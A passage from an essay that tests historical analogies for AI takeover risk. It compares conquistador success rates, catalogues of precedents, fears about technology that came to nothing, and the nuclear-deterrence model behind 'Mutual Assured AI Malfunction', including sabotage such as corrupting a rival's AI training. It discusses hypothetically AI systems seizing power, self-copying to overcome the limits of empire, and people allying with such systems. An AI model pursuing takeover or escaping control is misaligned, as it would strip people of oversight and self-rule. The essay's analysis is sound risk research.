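*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) reviews eight recent books that break with Prescott. Dyck, a historian, thinks scholars have spent most of five centuries on the misleading question of how a few Spaniards beat the armies of huge empires. Since the 1990s, historians have made more use of records in Indigenous languages and given much more weight to the Indigenous peoples who fought on the Spanish side. Stefan Rinke, for example, treats the fall of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as the culmination of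 a larger war among Mesoamericans. Alan Covey, writing on Peru, plays down both technology and disease.

The choice of historian affects one of Kokotajlo's main conclusions. Critics had told him that smallpox, rather than skill, defeated the Aztecs. After reading Prescott, he put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than 10% and possibly more than 50%, partly because Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. But much of the story of those months comes from Cortés's letters to his king, which he wrote to justify an expedition that had gone well beyond its orders. Dyck complains that many histories of the conquest rework these letters without much criticism.

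When a reader recommended newer books, Kokotajlo replied that they were "arguably more tendentious" than Prescott's. He has a point, since the newer historians want to restore Indigenous people to the story, and that aim influences what they include. But Prescott had aims too, and historians can be as selective when telling a story as when making an argument. Kokotajlo did accept that he should read several perspectives.

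Old and new accounts agree that Cortés had many allies. Kokotajlo himself put them at 98% of Cortés's army. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman 2025), a blog essay based on the memoir of Cortés's soldier Bernal Díaz and a popular history by Kim MacQuarrie, describes about 400 Spaniards, later more than 1,000, subjugating an empire of about six million. With 1,000 Spaniards, that is one for every 6,000 inhabitants. But if those 1,000 made up 2% of the army, the army had 50,000 men, or one for every 120 inhabitants.

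The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. A coder could record their alliance as bandwagoning with Spain or as balancing against Tenochtitlan, and Bavaria's treaty with France presents the same choice. If it was balancing, a regional coalition defeated the regional hegemon, and the Spaniards ended up with most of the gains.

This weakens Kokotajlo's argument less than the popular story, because he had already said that conquerors win by collecting allies. But it does suggest that the Aztecs' enemies mattered at least as much as Spanish cunning. The corresponding danger with AI would be people who join forces with a system against their own rivals.

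### Counting the expeditions

Somebody at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that no other empires there were as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas.

To find out how often small forces succeed, a researcher needs a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case supposedly belongs. One possible class is European invasions of the American mainland. The rule might include any expedition in which at least 150 Europeans set out to control a region that no European yet ruled, and arrived between 1519 and 1540. An expedition counts as a success if it controlled most of the region's people five years after arriving. The table applies the rule to twelve well-known expeditions.

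| Leader | Region | Arrived | In control five years later? | Region under Spanish rule in 1600? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Central Mexico | 1519 | Yes | Yes |
| Ponce de León | Florida | 1521 | No | No |
| Alvarado | Guatemalan highlands | 1524 | Partly | Yes |
| Montejo | Yucatán | 1527 | No | Yes |
| Narváez | Florida | 1528 | No | No |
| Agents of the Welser bank | Venezuela | 1529 | Partly | Partly |
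| Pizarro | Peru | 1532 | Yes | Yes |
| Alvarado | Quito | 1534 | No | Yes |
| Almagro | Chile | 1536 | No | Partly |
| Quesada | Colombian highlands | 1537 | Yes | Yes |
| De Soto | Southeast of today's United States | 1539 | No | No |
| Coronado | Southwest of today's United States | 1540 | No | No |

Three of the twelve succeeded (25%), or five (42%) if the two partial successes are counted. Guatemala is a partial success because Pedro de Alvarado's allies there, the Kaqchikel Maya, rebelled against him twice. Dyck also describes Alvarado's failure at Quito, where he lost many people crossing the snowbound Andes and then discovered that Diego de Almagro had already founded a Spanish town.

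Some of the failures fit Kokotajlo's guess. About 300 men marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez, and four reached Mexico. But Florida's Calusa drove out Juan Ponce de León and fatally wounded him, and the Maya pushed Francisco de Montejo out of Yucatán. Neither people had an empire. The reader who recommended newer books to Kokotajlo suggested that the Maya resisted better because they were already fragmented. If so, the two famous conquests are unusual partly because an invader who captured one ruler could give orders to millions.

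Counting by region gives a more alarming result. If Florida and the rest of the Southeast count as one region, there are ten regions. Spain ruled six of them by 1600, or eight including the partial cases, a rate of 60–80%. Alvarado's failure at Quito did not spare the people who lived there, because other Spaniards conquered it anyway.

The success rate of a single expedition matters to a would-be conqueror, but people facing invasion want to know whether they will still be independent after the last expedition has come. If five expeditions come and each has a 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%. Similarly, a low chance that any one AI system could seize power offers little protection if many systems get an opportunity.

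That sum treats the attempts as independent, but they were not. According to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Pizarro consulted Cortés before he left, while the Incas had heard nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs. Defenders could learn too, and some Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder.

The twelve expeditions are not a complete list, and people may remember them because they ended in triumph or disaster. A better list could start from the licences that the Spanish crown issued to would-be conquerors before anyone knew who would succeed. That list would omit Cortés, who had no royal licence to conquer Mexico.

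Other reference classes give different success rates. Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz but failed at Calicut and Aden, a rate of three in five. Chinese fleets beat Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522. Among attempts to rule the whole world, the rate is zero. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant asked why no world empire had arisen if each conquest makes the next one easier. Another answered that distance, language and weak loyalties make large empires harder to hold. Those obstacles might matter much less to an AI that can copy itself, but that is a claim about AI that the history of the conquistadors can't settle.

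All these counts except the last, which concerns a much bigger prize, are consistent with the claim that a small force can take over a large society. But the count by expedition contradicts the claim that such a force will usually win.

### A catalogue of precedents

In his essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), James Miller, an economist at Smith College, pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with past events. For the first, takeover by a more capable power, he gives about twenty examples. They include the conquests by Cortés, Pizarro, the Normans and the Manchus, the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him.

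Miller deliberately selected on the outcome, because he wanted precedents in which a similar pattern had already caused serious harm. This is a reasonable way to show a sceptic that each kind of failure has happened before. But he concludes that people are putting themselves into roles "that history has already shown to be fatally exposed", which is a claim about what usually happens in those roles.

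Such a list omits failed invasions, as Miller's example of the Normans shows. He attributes their victory at Hastings in 1066 to better cavalry, tactics and organisation. Less than three weeks earlier, the same English king had destroyed another invading army, led by Harald Hardrada of Norway, one of the most experienced commanders in Europe. That battle also helps to explain the English defeat at Hastings, because the English had to fight in Yorkshire and then hurry back south.

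Miller attributes the Bolsheviks' success to their control of telephone exchanges, bridges, stations and government buildings. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp's supporters occupied the government quarter in Berlin, but a general strike and uncooperative officials ended their coup within days. Comparing the two cases could show why holding the buildings was enough in Petrograd but not in Berlin, which might be useful to people who want to keep control of AI.

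Some of Miller's examples could also be listed as evidence for the opposite view. He presents Napoleon as a strategist whom no coalition of his contemporaries could easily match, and notes that only an enormous coalition finally dislodged him. Neorealists cite the same coalition as evidence that balancing works.

Miller openly acknowledges that he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI. In online comments, he says he used ChatGPT and Gemini and found their errors surprisingly uncorrelated. He also posted ChatGPT's description of how he works on papers with it, in which he starts with a core claim, has the model list examples and counterarguments, and keeps the strongest lines of argument.

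Two models can catch each other's errors about dates or names. They are less likely to catch each other's omissions, because companies train them on much of the same public writing, which covers Hastings far more than Hardrada's defeat. A model asked for twenty examples of a pattern will supply an equally impressive list of twenty whether the pattern occurs in 1% of cases or in half of them.

The essay's references include works on AI and economics but none on history. In a passage on the Ottoman Empire, Miller appeals to "historians of the 'Eastern question'" without naming one, so readers can't tell whose interpretation they are getting. Miller later agreed that the essay would have been stronger with examples of "successful defenses", which could be found with the same models used to find the takeovers.

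### Fears that came to nothing

The usual reassuring argument is that people tend to overestimate the dangers of new technology, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. This argument also relies on a list of historical examples. In a public debate in 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument that year, citing the myth of Prometheus and the fear of fire.

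LeCun pointed his audience to an online archive of old newspaper clippings with mistaken predictions about technology. Its compilers look for fears that now seem foolish, so nobody can use it to estimate how often fears are foolish. Critics call this survivorship bias, because the archive contains only technologies that survived the warnings about them.

A list of warnings that proved correct would look very different. In 1925 public-health scientists warned that lead in petrol would poison people. Companies sold leaded petrol for most of the century anyway, and the last country to use it in cars stopped in 2021. Critics of airships were right too. But collecting only such cases would be the same mistake in the other direction, so the survivorship objection defeats the reassuring argument without showing that AI is dangerous.

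The coding is also doubtful. According to LeCun, the Church feared that printing would cost it control over doctrine. Within seventy years of Gutenberg's Bible, printers were spreading Martin Luther's attacks on the Church across Germany, so the Church's fear was well founded, even if most people today are glad of the result. The Church did not simply oppose printing, since Gutenberg's press produced indulgences for it. LeCun added that the Ottoman Empire had banned the press and that, according to "some historian" he did not name, the ban had hastened its decline. Historians disagree about whether any sultan issued such a ban.

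A warning that people act on can later look like a false alarm. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the worst damage never came. Studies of deterrence face the same difficulty, because a threat that works may leave no crisis to study.

Suppose that 100 serious warnings about new technologies include 60 that were mistaken, 20 that were right but ignored, and 20 that were right and led people to prevent the harm. Someone who counts only outcomes will see harm in 20 cases and report that 80% of the warnings were followed by no harm, although 40% of the warnings were right. Someone who relies on an archive of foolish predictions will put the share of mistaken warnings at 100%, because the archive leaves out the warnings that were right.

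Even a careful count of past technologies can't include one that killed everybody, because nobody would have survived to record it. The absence of such a case is therefore weak evidence that it can't happen.

### Will rivals stop a dominant AI?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer a different kind of reassurance, based on power politics. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that no state will be able to win dominance through AI because its rivals will sabotage the attempt. Rivals could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt a system's training. If that failed, they could attack a data centre's power and cooling or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They think it already describes the situation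 of the AI superpowers.

They chose the nuclear analogy deliberately, rejecting comparisons with electricity and the printing press because these leave out the threat to national security. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but that history provides only one long standoff, with one outcome so far.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in the 77 years since then no country has used a nuclear weapon in war. If the true risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of going 77 years without one would be 0.99⁷⁷, or 46%. At 2% a year it would still be 21%. The record is therefore compatible both with a very safe system and with one that would more likely than not fail in the next 77 years.

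The cases of preventive action that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are a bigger problem for their argument. They say that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Scholars disagree about whether Russell wanted an attack or only the threat of one. Neither attack took place, and China tested a bomb in 1964. These episodes show that people consider preventive attacks when a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, but also that a great power may decide against them.

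A researcher could list nuclear weapons programmes and check which ones other states attacked or sabotaged. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. None of these three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. When the Soviet Union and China built their first bombs, no rival great power disabled either programme. The strategy concerns great powers, so the Soviet and Chinese cases are closer analogies than Stuxnet.

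The proposal's defenders can reply that sabotaging software is cheaper and easier to deny than bombing a reactor, and that a state facing permanent domination has more reason to act. Both points are sensible, but they depend on the features of data centres and the size of the stakes, and would be just as strong without the nuclear history.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, as an example of how rivals can protect a standoff by staying vulnerable. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, but the standoff continued. The treaty may have mattered less than its admirers think, or missile defences may never have become good enough to test the idea.

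The assumption that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI resembles the neorealist claim about balancing. Schroeder's examples of states that hid or joined the stronger side, and the ancient systems that fell under one ruler, are reasons to doubt that rivals will reliably act in time. The strategy also compares a state with sole control of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Many of the Aztecs' neighbours joined the conquistadors.

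*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only by threatening missile strikes on data centres, which could escalate to nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under the proposed system a state has to strike first, based on its own estimate of how far a rival's secret project has got.

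The lesson of the nuclear story also depends on which years it covers. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for suggesting a Manhattan Project for AI. A reader who stops in 1945 will think that a crash programme brings victory, but one who continues to the 1970s will expect a stalemate. Stuxnet has also been used to support different arguments. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model for stopping a dangerous project, while *Precedents for the Unprecedented* treats it as a preview of what a hostile AI could do to power grids and factories.

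### Should people stop using analogies?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks people should largely stop relying on analogies about AI risk and argue from detailed models of AI. He complains that people choose comparisons for the picture they evoke. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may attack its owner when it grows up, could equally have chosen a golden retriever. Each comparison shows that an outcome is possible, but not which outcome is more likely.

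Some people defend analogies as a starting point, because a comparison can quickly show where two people disagree and most listeners need a concrete example. Others point out that Barnett's expectation, that AI will fit into society much as current trends suggest, also depends on an informal judgement about which trends will continue. One proposal is to present analogies in pairs, such as the chimpanzee and the retriever, and explain why one fits better. This would be an improvement, but an author who picks both analogies can still choose a weak one for comparison.

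Barnett makes an exception for analogies that serve as examples in a reference class, if the researcher searches for every relevant case and not only those that suit the argument. This is the right standard for a claim about likelihood, but selection bias can still enter through the choice of class. The count of conquests ranged from zero to 80% depending on whether the class contained expeditions, regions or attempts to rule the world.

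The largest disagreement is about whether to compare AI to new tools or to new rivals. LeCun's cases are all tools, while Kokotajlo's are all groups of people with their own plans. Suppose there is a probability *q* that advanced AI will behave like a rival power, such rivals take over at a rate *b*, and the risk of takeover from tools is negligible. The overall risk is then *q* × *b*. With a hypothetical *b* of 25%, the risk is 12.5% if *q* is 50% and 2.5% if *q* is 10%. Better historical research could improve the estimate of *b*, but *q* depends on how AI systems behave and what people allow them to do.

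Some sceptics make the opposite complaint to Barnett's, that people worried about AI dismiss every precedent. Whenever someone cites a technology that spread slowly or a danger that proved manageable, they answer that AI is different. They can always imagine a system capable enough to escape the comparison, and nobody can check because the system does not exist yet. Schroeder accused the Elmans of protecting neorealism from evidence in much the same way.

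The complaint is fair when the difference is simply that AI will be more powerful, but it is weaker when someone names a specific difference and accepts the consequences. For example, electricity's failure to automate office work is little evidence about whether AI will, because AI can do the work itself. Someone can also consistently reject the printing press as a precedent because it had no aims of its own, and still use Cortés. But if they reject it because nothing in history resembles superintelligence, they have to give up Cortés as well.
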